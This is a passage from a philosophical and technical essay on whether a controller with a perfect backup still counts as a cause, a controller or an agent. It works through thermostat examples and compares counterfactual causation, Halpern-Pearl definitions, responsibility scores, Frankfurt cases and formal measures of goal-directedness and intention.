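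For repairs, it helps to vary a device's surroundings instead of removing it. *Optimizer* suggests judging an optimizer's robustness by how much its surroundings can change while it still succeeds. If a repairer disables the standby for an evening, a working main thermostat will still keep the room warm, but a painted box will almost certainly not. This test distinguishes the thermostat from the box even if the standby is perfect. Similarly, each of the two identical robots can handle nine disturbances without the other.

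The surroundings must include some in which the backup is missing. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* at first treated an empty board as an optimizing system, because small groups of stray cells die out and leave it empty again. The paper later withdrew the example because such cells die out around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify. A painted box tested only in rooms with a working standby would pass for the same reason.

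Assigning credit to each part is harder. One option is the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each part its average contribution across all the orders in which the parts could be added. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* uses it to divide a network's performance among its neurons and connections. Interchangeable parts get equal shares, so the two identical robots would each get credit for 3.5 of the seven disturbances they add to gravity's two.

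In the room, the main thermostat raises the probability of a warm evening by 0.999 if we add it first and by 0.01 if we add it after the standby, for an average of 0.5045. The standby raises it by 0.989 if added first and by nothing if added second, for an average of 0.4945. The two averages add up to 0.999, the full effect of removing both thermostats, while the effects of removing each one alone add up to only 0.01.

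This takes a lot of testing in larger systems. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* points out that a system of *n* genes has 2^*n* possible combinations of removals, and that researchers can hardly ever test them all. With 20 genes, there are more than a million combinations. The method it describes is designed to estimate each gene's contribution from a small sample of them.

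The shares give the standby thermostat nearly half the credit for a warm evening on which it never switched on, and they would be the same if the main thermostat had been idle instead. They may still be a fair way to divide the cost of the heating system between the two thermostats.

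## The third view: a backed-up controller is still a cause

Someone who had watched both thermostats all evening would say that the main thermostat warmed the room, because it switched the heating on and the standby did nothing. On the third view they would be right, even if a perfect standby had been ready to produce the same temperature. The Shapley values, by contrast, split the credit almost evenly between the two thermostats.

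Defending this view requires a sense of "cause" in which something can cause a result that would have happened anyway. The most natural definition of a cause rules this out, and philosophers have spent some fifty years trying to repair that definition, largely because of cases like the room.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The natural definition is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it amounts to a removal test for a single event. Hume stated a version of it in 1748, and David Lewis built the best-known modern theory around it in 1973. Much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts the problems that followed.

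In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's stone smashes the bottle a moment before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have smashed the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Yet almost everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

This is preemption, as in the room with a standby, because Suzy's throw forestalls Billy's. In symmetric overdetermination, two causes are each sufficient and neither forestalls the other. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a dry forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Neither passes the but-for test, so by that test the fire seems to have no cause.

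People are less sure what to say about the fire than about the bottle. Lewis thought cases of overdetermination like the fire were no use for testing a theory of causation, because people have no clear judgements about them. But the judgement about Suzy and the bottle is clear, so getting it wrong is a serious problem for a theory.

If both thermostats ran their heaters all evening and either heater would have been enough, the room would instead be a case of overdetermination. With perfectly reliable devices, removing one thermostat makes no difference in either case, so the removal test can't tell the two apart.

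### Lewis's chains

Lewis first replied that a cause can be linked to its effect through several steps. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired instead. But the death does depend on the bullet in mid-flight, since by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's taking aim. Lewis counted any such chain of dependent steps as causation, so the first assassin's taking aim is a cause of the death, while the second's is not because no such chain connects it to the death.

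The reply works because the backup drops out before the main process is complete, a case Lewis called early preemption. Billy never drops out, so at every moment of its flight Suzy's stone could have vanished and the bottle would still have broken. Lewis called this late preemption, and here the chains don't show that Suzy's throw was a cause.

They don't help with an ordinary standby thermostat either, because it stays ready all night. If the main heater cut out at nine or ten o'clock, the standby would take over, so the warm room doesn't depend on any stage of the main heater's work. If the standby instead locked itself off for the night as soon as the main heater came on, the warm room would depend on the main heater from then on, and Lewis would have his chain of dependence.

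Defining the effect as the room's exact temperature would make it depend on the main thermostat, since the standby might have kept the room half a degree cooler, but it would also create too many causes. Lewis rejected the equivalent move for the bottle for this reason. Someone who eats dinner before drinking poison dies more slowly, but we would not normally say that the dinner caused the death. By the same standard, a cat asleep on the sofa would count as a cause because it also changes the room's exact temperature.

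Lewis's next suggestion, from 1986, fits the thermostat case better. He proposed that if a process is a cause when it runs alone, an identical process is also a cause when a backup is present. In a room with the same main thermostat but no standby, the sensing and switching are the same, and the room's warmth depends on them. On Lewis's proposal, the main thermostat is therefore still a cause with the standby installed. This is close to the complaint that cutting the standby's wire should not change what the main thermostat is doing.

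Lewis became dissatisfied with this account too, partly because of an example in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so the major's order moved them. But they also heard the sergeant's order, just as they would have if the major had been silent, so under this account it would also count as a cause.

In 2000 Lewis turned to influence, meaning roughly that small changes to a cause change whether, when or how the effect happens. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier, the bottle would have broken a little earlier, while a small change to Billy's throw would have changed nothing. But a large enough change to Billy's throw would have mattered, so we have to decide how large a change to consider. Similarly, turning the standby's dial up slightly has no effect, but turning it above the main thermostat's setting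 puts the standby in control.

### Holding part of the evening fixed

The approach that now dominates the subject uses small models made of variables and equations. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential version in 2001. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler one, which works as follows:

1. List the relevant facts as variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others.
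2. Check that the candidate cause and the effect both actually happened.
3. Choose some of the other variables, or none, and freeze them at the values they actually had.
4. Change the candidate and work out everything that is not frozen. If the effect disappears for some choice of frozen variables, the candidate passes.
5. Strip the candidate of anything it doesn't need, so that "Suzy threw and sneezed" is not a cause.

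To test Suzy's throw, we freeze the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we then remove Suzy's throw, nothing hits the bottle and it does not break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whatever we freeze, Suzy's stone still hits the bottle when we remove his throw.

The result depends on having a variable for whether each stone hit. A cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, treats Suzy and Billy alike. Halpern compares this to evidence in court. To show which of two gunmen killed someone, a lawyer might point out that the bullet entered from the left, where only one of them was standing.

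The equivalent evidence for the room is a record of which thermostat switched on the heating. On a cold evening with a working standby, the main thermostat heats the room if it is in place, the standby heats the room if it is in place and the main one is not heating, and the room is warm if either of them heats it. If we remove the main thermostat while holding fixed the fact that the standby did not heat, nothing heats the room and it goes cold, so the main thermostat is a cause of the room being warm.

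If we remove the standby instead, the main thermostat keeps heating no matter what else we hold fixed, so the standby is not a cause. The painted box is not a cause either, because it appears in none of the equations.

On one evening in a hundred, the standby's relay sticks, and then the main thermostat passes even the but-for test. So, leaving aside the freak warm wind, the main thermostat causes the room to be warm on every cold evening, though removing it would change the result on only one in a hundred.

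This model treats the evening as a single step because Halpern's equations must not be circular. A real thermostat and the temperature affect each other, so a more detailed model would need separate variables for different times, such as the temperature at eight o'clock and the heater's state a minute later.

The result is different in cases of overdetermination, such as when two heaters run all evening and either alone would keep the room warm. Whichever variables we freeze, the room's warmth doesn't depend on just one heater. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the two heaters together as a cause and each one as part of that cause. The 2001 version counts each heater as a cause by itself, because it also lets us suppose that the other is switched off.

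Unequal contributions give less tidy results. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, they are a cause only together. If it takes 80, the larger company is the only cause, although Halpern notes that in law one would typically want to count the smaller one too. By the same reasoning, the weaker of two heaters running side by side could be a cause on a bitter night when both are needed, no part of the cause on a cold night when only the stronger could heat the room alone, and part of the cause on a mild night when either could.

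### An antidote with the same equations

Another of Halpern's examples raises a problem for this treatment of the thermostats. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the survival. That seems wrong, since the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

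The poisoning case has the same equations as the room with a working standby thermostat. The victim survives if there is antidote or there is no poison, and there is no poison exactly when there is no antidote. The room is warm if the main thermostat or the standby heats it, and the standby heats it exactly when the main thermostat does not. A definition that used only the equations would have to treat the antidote and the main thermostat alike.

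Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore any test that relies on a situation less normal than the actual one. Poisoned coffee with no antidote contradicts the assassin's plan, so that test drops out. But the test for the main thermostat relies on a room where the main thermostat is gone and a working standby stays off, which contradicts the way the standby works. If that test drops out too, the only way left to make the room cold is to remove both thermostats, which would make them equal joint causes, like the two heaters.

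A defender of the third view could return to the 2001 version and imagine that the standby thermostat is not installed, rather than installed but failing to start. A room with one thermostat is normal, so the main thermostat then passes, and that version's other conditions still exclude the standby.

The equations also leave out a difference between the cases. The cold was there whichever thermostat was on the wall, whereas the antidote caused the only danger it countered. This is probably why people hesitate over the bodyguard but not the thermostat, and it is a reason to trust the ordinary judgement about the thermostat even though the formal definitions need adjusting to agree with it.

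### Degrees of responsibility

So far, a candidate has either been a cause or not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give it a score instead. A candidate scores 0 if it is not a cause and 1/(*k* + 1) if it is, where *k* is the smallest number of other things we would have to change to make the result depend on the candidate.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Any one voter's ballot would be decisive only if five of the others had switched sides, making the vote 6–5, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the original vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would already be decisive and would score 1. The scores add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

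Suzy scores 1/2, because her throw would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown. Billy scores 0. Suzy's score depends on ruling out unreasonable situations, as Chockler and Halpern suggest. Otherwise, we could hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit, which would make her throw decisive without any changes and raise her score to 1. That situation is unreasonable because it has Billy throwing at an intact bottle and missing, when he never misses.

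With the same restriction, a main thermostat with *k* working standbys scores 1/(*k* + 1), because we would have to remove all *k* standbys to make it decisive. It scores 1 with no standbys, 1/2 with one and 1/10 with nine, while each standby scores 0.

Halpern admits the formula is "naive" and mentions 1/2^*k* as an alternative, in which the score falls faster as backups are added. There is some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, though later work suggests they also consider how many ways there are to make someone's action decisive.

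The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, both from game theory, are useful comparisons. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) note in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that researchers often use such measures to define blame and responsibility. Suppose there are *n* perfectly reliable controllers, any one of which would be enough. If we add them in a random order, only the first makes a difference, so each has a Shapley value of 1/*n*. A controller's Banzhaf index is the fraction of combinations of the other controllers in which adding it would change the result. Only the empty combination qualifies, out of 2^(*n*−1), so each controller's index is 1/2^(*n*−1).

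| Controllers, one of them active | Responsibility of the active one | Responsibility of each standby | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf index of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | none present | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

For the active controller, the responsibility score equals the Shapley value, and Halpern's alternative formula would equal the Banzhaf index. These matches hold only when any one controller is enough. In the 11–0 vote, each voter has a Shapley value of 1/11 and a Banzhaf index of about 0.25, but a responsibility of 1/6.

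The measures differ mainly in how they treat the standbys. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index depend only on which groups of controllers would keep the room warm, so neither can distinguish the active controller from an equally reliable standby. The responsibility score can, because it starts from what actually happened.

The standby in the original room is not perfectly reliable, but this changes little. The main thermostat's responsibility is 1/2 on 99 evenings in 100 and 1 on the evening when the relay sticks, for an average of 0.505. This equals its Shapley value if we ignore the freak warm wind. The standby's responsibility is 0 on every evening.

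### Idle backups and shared credit

An obvious objection is that adding nine idle standbys reduces the main thermostat's score from 1 to 1/10, though it senses and switches exactly as before. The third view was supposed to avoid this problem, which the first view had with the wire that someone secretly cuts.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found a version in which the agent provides the backup. An assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity, and the victim dies. If the assassin had no further plans, their responsibility score for the death is 1. If they would have used a second opportunity after missing the first, the score is 1/2, so a more determined assassin is rated less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting changes to the agent's own actions, which makes the score 1 in both cases.

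The correction would work for a thermostat with a spare relay inside its casing. It would work for a thermostat with a separate standby only if we counted the two devices as one agent, but then the score would no longer distinguish between them.

The better reply is that the score measures how widely the credit for a result is shared, not anyone's ability to bring it about. Each voter has one vote whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5. A designer may even want low scores. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a computer system that should answer every request with a grant, and answers one request with three grants. The requirement is still met if any one grant is deleted, so a standard check that changes one element at a time finds that none of them matters. Each grant still has a responsibility of 1/3.

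That score means the system could lose any two of the grants and still do its job. Similarly, the score of 1/10 means the room could lose nine thermostats and still be warm. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest using the scores to measure fault tolerance, for which engineers also have their own importance measures.

This is a fair reply, but it means that the score describes the whole room as much as the main thermostat, so it can't measure how strongly the main thermostat optimizes. On that question, the third view offers only its yes-or-no verdict, which the number of standbys does not affect.

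The verdict is limited because being a cause of the result is not enough to make something a controller. A heater that had jammed on and happened to give out the right amount of heat for that night would also have caused the warm room, but it senses nothing and would have overheated the room on a milder night.

### What the standby explains

A landlord who bought the standby got something for the money, even if it has had no responsibility for any warm evening so far. The standby has what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "virtual" control over the result. Unlike a factor that actively produces a result, a factor with only virtual control does nothing as long as things go as they should, but would step in if they didn't.

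One of Pettit's illustrations is a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they have nothing to do with why it rolls straight. But if something knocked it sideways they would keep it on course, and so they explain why its straight path is secure. Pettit uses the idea to defend economists who explain behaviour by self-interest. People may act mostly from habit and custom, without a thought for their own advantage, and yet drop a habit once it starts to cost them too much. Self-interest would then explain why the habits that survive are so stable, though it did not produce them. (Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility have a similar structure, with someone who would intervene only if a person were about to choose differently.)

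Pettit's distinction fits the thermostats well. The standby explains why the room would almost certainly have been warm even if the main thermostat had failed, but not why it was warm last night. An investigator who removes only the standby will find no effect, because the standby changes the room's temperature only when the main thermostat is out of action.

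## The fourth view: control lies in how a system would respond

On the fourth view, the main thermostat is a controller and a jammed heater is not, because only the thermostat would respond to a change in the weather. A standby device ready to take over doesn't change this, because the main thermostat would respond the same way without it.

Philosophers developed a version of this idea in the debate about free will, where the backup is a person who would intervene.

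### Jones, Smith and Black

Many people have thought we are morally responsible for an action only if we could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969 with a kind of case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) retells. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black wants this too and would rather Jones did it unprompted, but has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if he shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, while Black does nothing. Jones seems responsible, even though Black's arrangements meant he could not have avoided shooting Smith.

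John Martin Fischer, later joined by Mark Ravizza, distinguished regulative control from guidance control. Someone has regulative control over an outcome if they can both bring it about and refrain from doing so. Guidance control concerns only how they actually act. Black deprives Jones of regulative control over the shooting, but Jones still has guidance control because the shooting comes from his own deliberation, and Fischer thinks guidance control is enough for responsibility. Similarly, a main thermostat with a perfect standby has no regulative control over whether the room ends the evening warm, but it may still have guidance control.

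On Fischer's account, a person has guidance control over an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons. That is, the process would have led to a different action in a reasonable range of cases where there was good reason to act differently.

This leads to an objection. Suppose Frank Zappa is playing the banjo and would normally switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon in this example, wants the banjo to continue and would manipulate Zappa if he showed any sign of stopping. With Garcia there, Zappa would keep playing the banjo whatever Hendrix said. Zappa therefore seems not to respond to reasons, and Garcia seems to have taken away his guidance control as well, even though Garcia does nothing.

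Fischer replies that the mechanism that actually produced the action has to respond, and this mechanism is only part of the whole person in his circumstances. Zappa's deliberation led him to play the banjo. If Garcia had been absent and Hendrix had made his request, the same deliberation would have led Zappa to play the guitar. Fischer thinks it fair to leave Garcia out because Garcia played no part in what actually happened.

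Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of test shows. Kadri Vihvelin and others also look at how an agent's capacities would work without interference, but conclude that Jones could have done otherwise, even with Black standing by. Fischer thinks such tests show only the control Jones exercised in acting as he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the question open.

The thermostat is an easier case in one respect, because the standby leaves the main thermostat alone, whereas Black and Garcia would take over the agent's own behaviour. The main thermostat would stay off on a mild night with or without the standby, so an investigator can observe how it responds without removing anything. They only have to record when it switches as well as how warm the room gets. A safety device that forced the main thermostat's switch on whenever the room cooled would be a closer match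 for Garcia. An investigator would have to disconnect that device to find out what the thermostat would do by itself.

### Would it adapt?

A thermostat responds to the temperature, but Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents*, require a more demanding kind of response. They count a system as an agent when it would change its policy, the rule that fixes what it does in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A firm would set a different price if it knew that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, however well it stops the water.

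The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter started putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that had time to learn this would go left instead. It would need that time, because if the experimenter moved the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge, even a very clever mouse would still go right.

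For a thermostat, the equivalent change is to make the heater cool the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, making it colder, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from such a process.

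So a thermostat can be a controller without being an agent. It responds to changes in temperature, but only its designers would respond if its switching had different effects.

A good standby can hide even the designers' response. Suppose the designers know that a perfect standby will make up for any mistake. If an experimenter reverses the main heater, the designers have little reason to rewire the main thermostat, since the room will be warm anyway. They might respond only if the experimenter also disabled the standby. Experiments that change one thing at a time can therefore miss an agent, much as single removals can miss a controller.

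### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on how far a system behaves as though it had a goal. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses entropy as a measure of how random a policy is. The calculation has five steps:

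1. Choose the decision to study and a utility function.
2. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could reach.
3. For each level, find the most random policy that reaches it. Together, these policies represent agents with every degree of competence, with as few other assumptions as possible.
4. See which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour, by averaging the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to each action the system takes.
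5. Subtract the average for a pure guess, which gives every action the same probability.

If a mouse can go in two directions and always goes towards the cheese, the best policy predicts every move with certainty, so its average log probability is ln 1 = 0. Random guessing averages ln ½, or about −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.69. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make its score negative.

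To apply this to the room, suppose it is equally likely to start each evening cold or already warm, and the thermostat either heats or stays off. The right choice is to heat a cold room and stay off in a warm one, which always leaves the room in the target band. After a wrong choice, a backup that can both heat and cool corrects the temperature with probability *r*. Utility is 1 if the room ends in the band and 0 otherwise.

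A policy that makes the right choice with probability *a* has an expected utility of *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, which equals *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If *r* is below 1, each level of expected utility corresponds to a single value of *a*, and the most random policy at that level is right with probability *a* on both kinds of evening. The set of these policies, one for each accuracy from 0 to 1, is the same for every such *r*. A thermostat that is always right matches the policy with *a* = 1 and scores ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two actions.

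If *r* is exactly 1, every policy has an expected utility of 1, and the most random way to reach that level is to toss a coin. A coin toss predicts the thermostat's behaviour no better than guessing, so the score is 0.

| Chance that the backup corrects a wrong choice | Thermostat's gain in probability over a coin toss | Score if always right | Score if right 80% of the time | Score of a heater jammed on |
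| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0000005 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score therefore doesn't depend on how much difference the thermostat makes, provided that it makes some. MacDermott and colleagues wanted the score to stay the same when we add a constant to every utility or multiply every utility by the same nonzero number, and they prove that it does. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.99 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying the utilities by 0.01 and adding 0.99, so the score doesn't change. Raising *r* to 1 amounts to multiplying them by zero, which the proof excludes.

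This mostly supports the fourth view. Unlike Yudkowsky's averaged bits, the score clearly separates a thermostat with a good backup from a painted box, which never heats, is right half the time and scores 0. The jammed heater is also right half the time and scores 0. But this separation depends on the evenings varying. If nine evenings in ten started cold, the heater and the box would each score about 0.37, because the heater would be mostly right and the box mostly wrong. If every evening started cold, both would score 0.69, the same as the thermostat.

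Making a goal easier can lower the score in other ways. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal on a small windy grid without going over a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square long and 18.9 when it was four squares long. A longer goal lets more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The room allows only two actions, and an imperfect backup makes the wrong one nearly as good as the right one, but never equally good.

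The drop at *r* = 1 would look less sudden in practice. The published algorithm searches for the best-predicting policy in small steps, each proportional to a difference in expected utility. With *r* at 0.99, the steps are 100 times smaller than with no backup and the search has 100 times as far to go, so it takes about 10,000 times as many steps. Stopping the search early would give a score that is too low.

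### Two paths that cancel

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero if there is no causal path from its decisions to the utility (Proposition 3.3). A thermostat in the house next door scores zero for this reason, since it has no effect on this room. The zero at *r* = 1 has a different cause, because the main thermostat does have causal paths to the room's temperature. One runs through its own heater and another through the backup, which acts when the thermostat makes a wrong choice. With a perfect backup, the effects along these paths cancel exactly.

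In both cases every policy gets the same expected utility, so the score is zero. But if someone disables the backup, the main thermostat's score returns to 0.69, while the neighbour's thermostat still scores 0. A model that left out the backup could hide this difference. In that model, the main thermostat's choice would have no effect on the final temperature, so whoever drew it might well leave out the arrow from the choice to the temperature.

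The score also depends on which outcome we choose. If the backup takes 15 minutes to respond and we base the utility on the temperature after 10 minutes, the main thermostat would score 0.69 even with a perfect backup. There is a limit to how early an outcome we can choose, because if the utility is about the policy's own actions, any policy without randomness can get the maximum score, even that of a heater jammed on.

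MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score reflects the evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a low score need not mean a system has no goal. The score also covers only the situations the system actually meets. They suggest that measuring it again after changing the environment might help. Disabling the backup for some evenings is one such change, and it serves the same purpose as imagining Garcia gone.

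### Performance compared with ability

A thermostat might score badly because its sensor is poor, even if it makes full use of what the sensor can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from its use by calculating this ratio:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

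Researchers tested language models on tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks when each measurement of a block's height is unreliable. They tested each model on the separate parts of a task, such as estimating one height, and used the results to predict how well it could do on the whole task. Most of the models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, did worse than predicted on at least some tasks. They often took too few measurements, although they had taken more when measuring was the only task.

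Suppose a thermostat can make the right choice 90% of the time but does so only 80% of the time, and random choices are right 50% of the time. The ratio's numerator is (1 − *r*) × 0.3 and its denominator is (1 − *r*) × 0.4, so the ratio is 0.75 for every *r* below 1. At *r* = 1 it is 0/0, which is undefined. That seems a better answer than zero, because performance can't show whether a thermostat is using its abilities when performance doesn't depend on them.

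An almost perfect backup makes the ratio hard to estimate. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on each task at each number of blocks. With *r* at 0.99, a thermostat that chose at random would have no failures in 30 evenings about 86% of the time, and its record would then be the same as that of a thermostat that was always right.

### Switching on the heating in order to be warm

Some definitions of intention use a test that resembles a removal test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple version, in which an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. Alice waters her plants, but she would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money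 and destroys Alice's car, which was inside. He would want the fire just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

Suppose a landlord decides each cold evening whether to switch on the main heating. By this test, a landlord with no standby who switches it on intends to warm the room. If the landlord knows there is a perfect standby, leaving the main heating off would already be just as good, without any further guarantee of warmth, so a landlord who switches it on anyway doesn't intend to warm the room by doing so.

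If the standby works 99 times in 100, leaving the heating off is slightly worse, and a guarantee of warmth would remove the difference. By the simple test, the landlord therefore has the intention for every *r* below 1, and the predictability score likewise stays at 0.69.

However, Ward and colleagues refine the test to deal with luck. They imagine a spy who sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal gets lost and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy has not intentionally caused this. The final definition is therefore based on the smallest set of circumstances in which the agent needs the guarantee. For the landlord, these are only the evenings when the standby's relay would have stuck. On the other 99 evenings in 100, the landlord does not intentionally cause the room to be warm, despite switching on the heating for the same reason every time and not knowing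 which evenings are which. The refinement was meant to exclude lucky results, but it also excludes results that a backup would have secured, and so brings back the counterfactual impact of 0.01.

An earlier definition, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), avoids this. An agent intends to affect a variable, such as the room's temperature, if some alternative action would be at least as good once the variable had the value that the chosen action would give it. Such an agent intends a particular value if that value is possible given the action and no other possible value would be better for the agent. A surgeon who intends to affect whether a patient lives doesn't intend the patient's death, even though it is possible, because survival would be better. On this definition, the landlord intends a warm room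 every evening as long as *r* is below 1.

Ward and colleagues object that the older definition can pick the wrong outcome. They describe a program that recommends videos and benefits when the user keeps watching. The program does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. Under the older definition, the program intends only the watching that happens while the user is asleep. The newer definition correctly picks out the watching that the program brings about, though the older one handles the landlord case better.

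Both definitions compare an action with a chosen set of alternatives, and an alternative that secures the same outcome can act like a backup. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

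Ward and colleagues state as a general result that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. Their definition does not quite imply this when there is a standby. Suppose the standby never fails, but the landlord wants to spare it wear. A warm room at the end of the evening is worth 1 unit to the landlord, and so is an evening when the standby never runs. Switching on the main heating gives 2 units and leaving it off gives 1. If only the warm room is guaranteed, leaving the main heating off still gives 1, because the standby still runs. If only the standby's staying off is guaranteed, it also gives 1, because the room is cold. Leaving the main heating off gives 2 units only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so by the definition the landlord intends both, including a warm room that was certain anyway. This seems right, since the landlord's aim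 was to have the room warm without using the standby.

Intentions also depend on what the agent believes. A landlord who has never heard of the standby intends to warm the room every evening, however reliable the standby is, and that intention doesn't change if someone secretly cuts the standby's wire. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly tie blame to what the agent believes or should believe. Leaving aside the burden of acting differently, they measure blame by the most that any other action would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, using the probabilities the agent had or should have had. Jones knows nothing about Black and has no reason to suspect him, so his blame for Smith's death can be as high as 1. If Jones had known that Black would make him shoot anyway, his blame would be 0.

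Many people would still blame Jones in that second case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get a similar result in their example of a group of fishermen who exhaust the fish stocks. A fisherman who justifiably expects the others to overfish gets very little blame, because his restraint would hardly have helped. They find this "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest also treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blame is close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them.

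We can sometimes test for intention without knowing an agent's beliefs, by securing the outcome in advance and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still headed for the far end, which is evidence that getting the coin was not its reason for going there. The landlord would probably leave the heating off after learning that the room was sure to be warm, but a thermostat would keep following the same rule, because nobody can tell it about the guarantee.

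### Black holes, yellow cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese. Whichever way the mouse runs, it ends up in the hole, so we can't tell random running from an excellent strategy for reaching black holes. They think whether Proposition 3.3 covers this case depends on how we draw the model, because the mouse's choices lead it through different places before the same end.

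A perfect backup has the same effect as the black hole, since every choice leads to the same result. But the thermostat would still heat a cold room if the backup were gone, whereas the mouse would presumably show no special interest in the place where the black hole used to be. The example is therefore a stronger objection to measuring goal-directedness in one fixed environment than to the fourth view itself.

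Another of their objections is harder to answer by changing the conditions. A mouse may reliably find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Similarly, a thermostat keeps its own sensor at the right temperature, which keeps the room warm only because the sensor and the room are usually at the same temperature. A candle under the sensor would leave the room cold. We can test for that case, but there are endless possible goals that match in every condition tried so far and differ in the next one. Rajcic and Søgaard make the same point about whether a mouse wants any cheese or only mozzarella.

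Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that too many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, though they say the choice of classifier may partly explain the result. A thermostat is much easier to inspect, because anyone who opens the casing can see what the sensor switches.

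Their last difficulty arises when a second mouse enters the grid. Both mice can smell the cheese and choose their directions at the same moment. In the cooperative version, both benefit if either one finds it. If both always run towards the cheese, each is a perfect backup for the other. On the predictability measure, each mouse scores 0 when we treat the other's behaviour as fixed, because the other will find the cheese anyway. If we treat the two choices as a single agent's, the score is at least 0.69 out of a possible 1.39. As with two perfectly reliable thermostats, we detect the joint effect only by varying the behaviour of both mice together.

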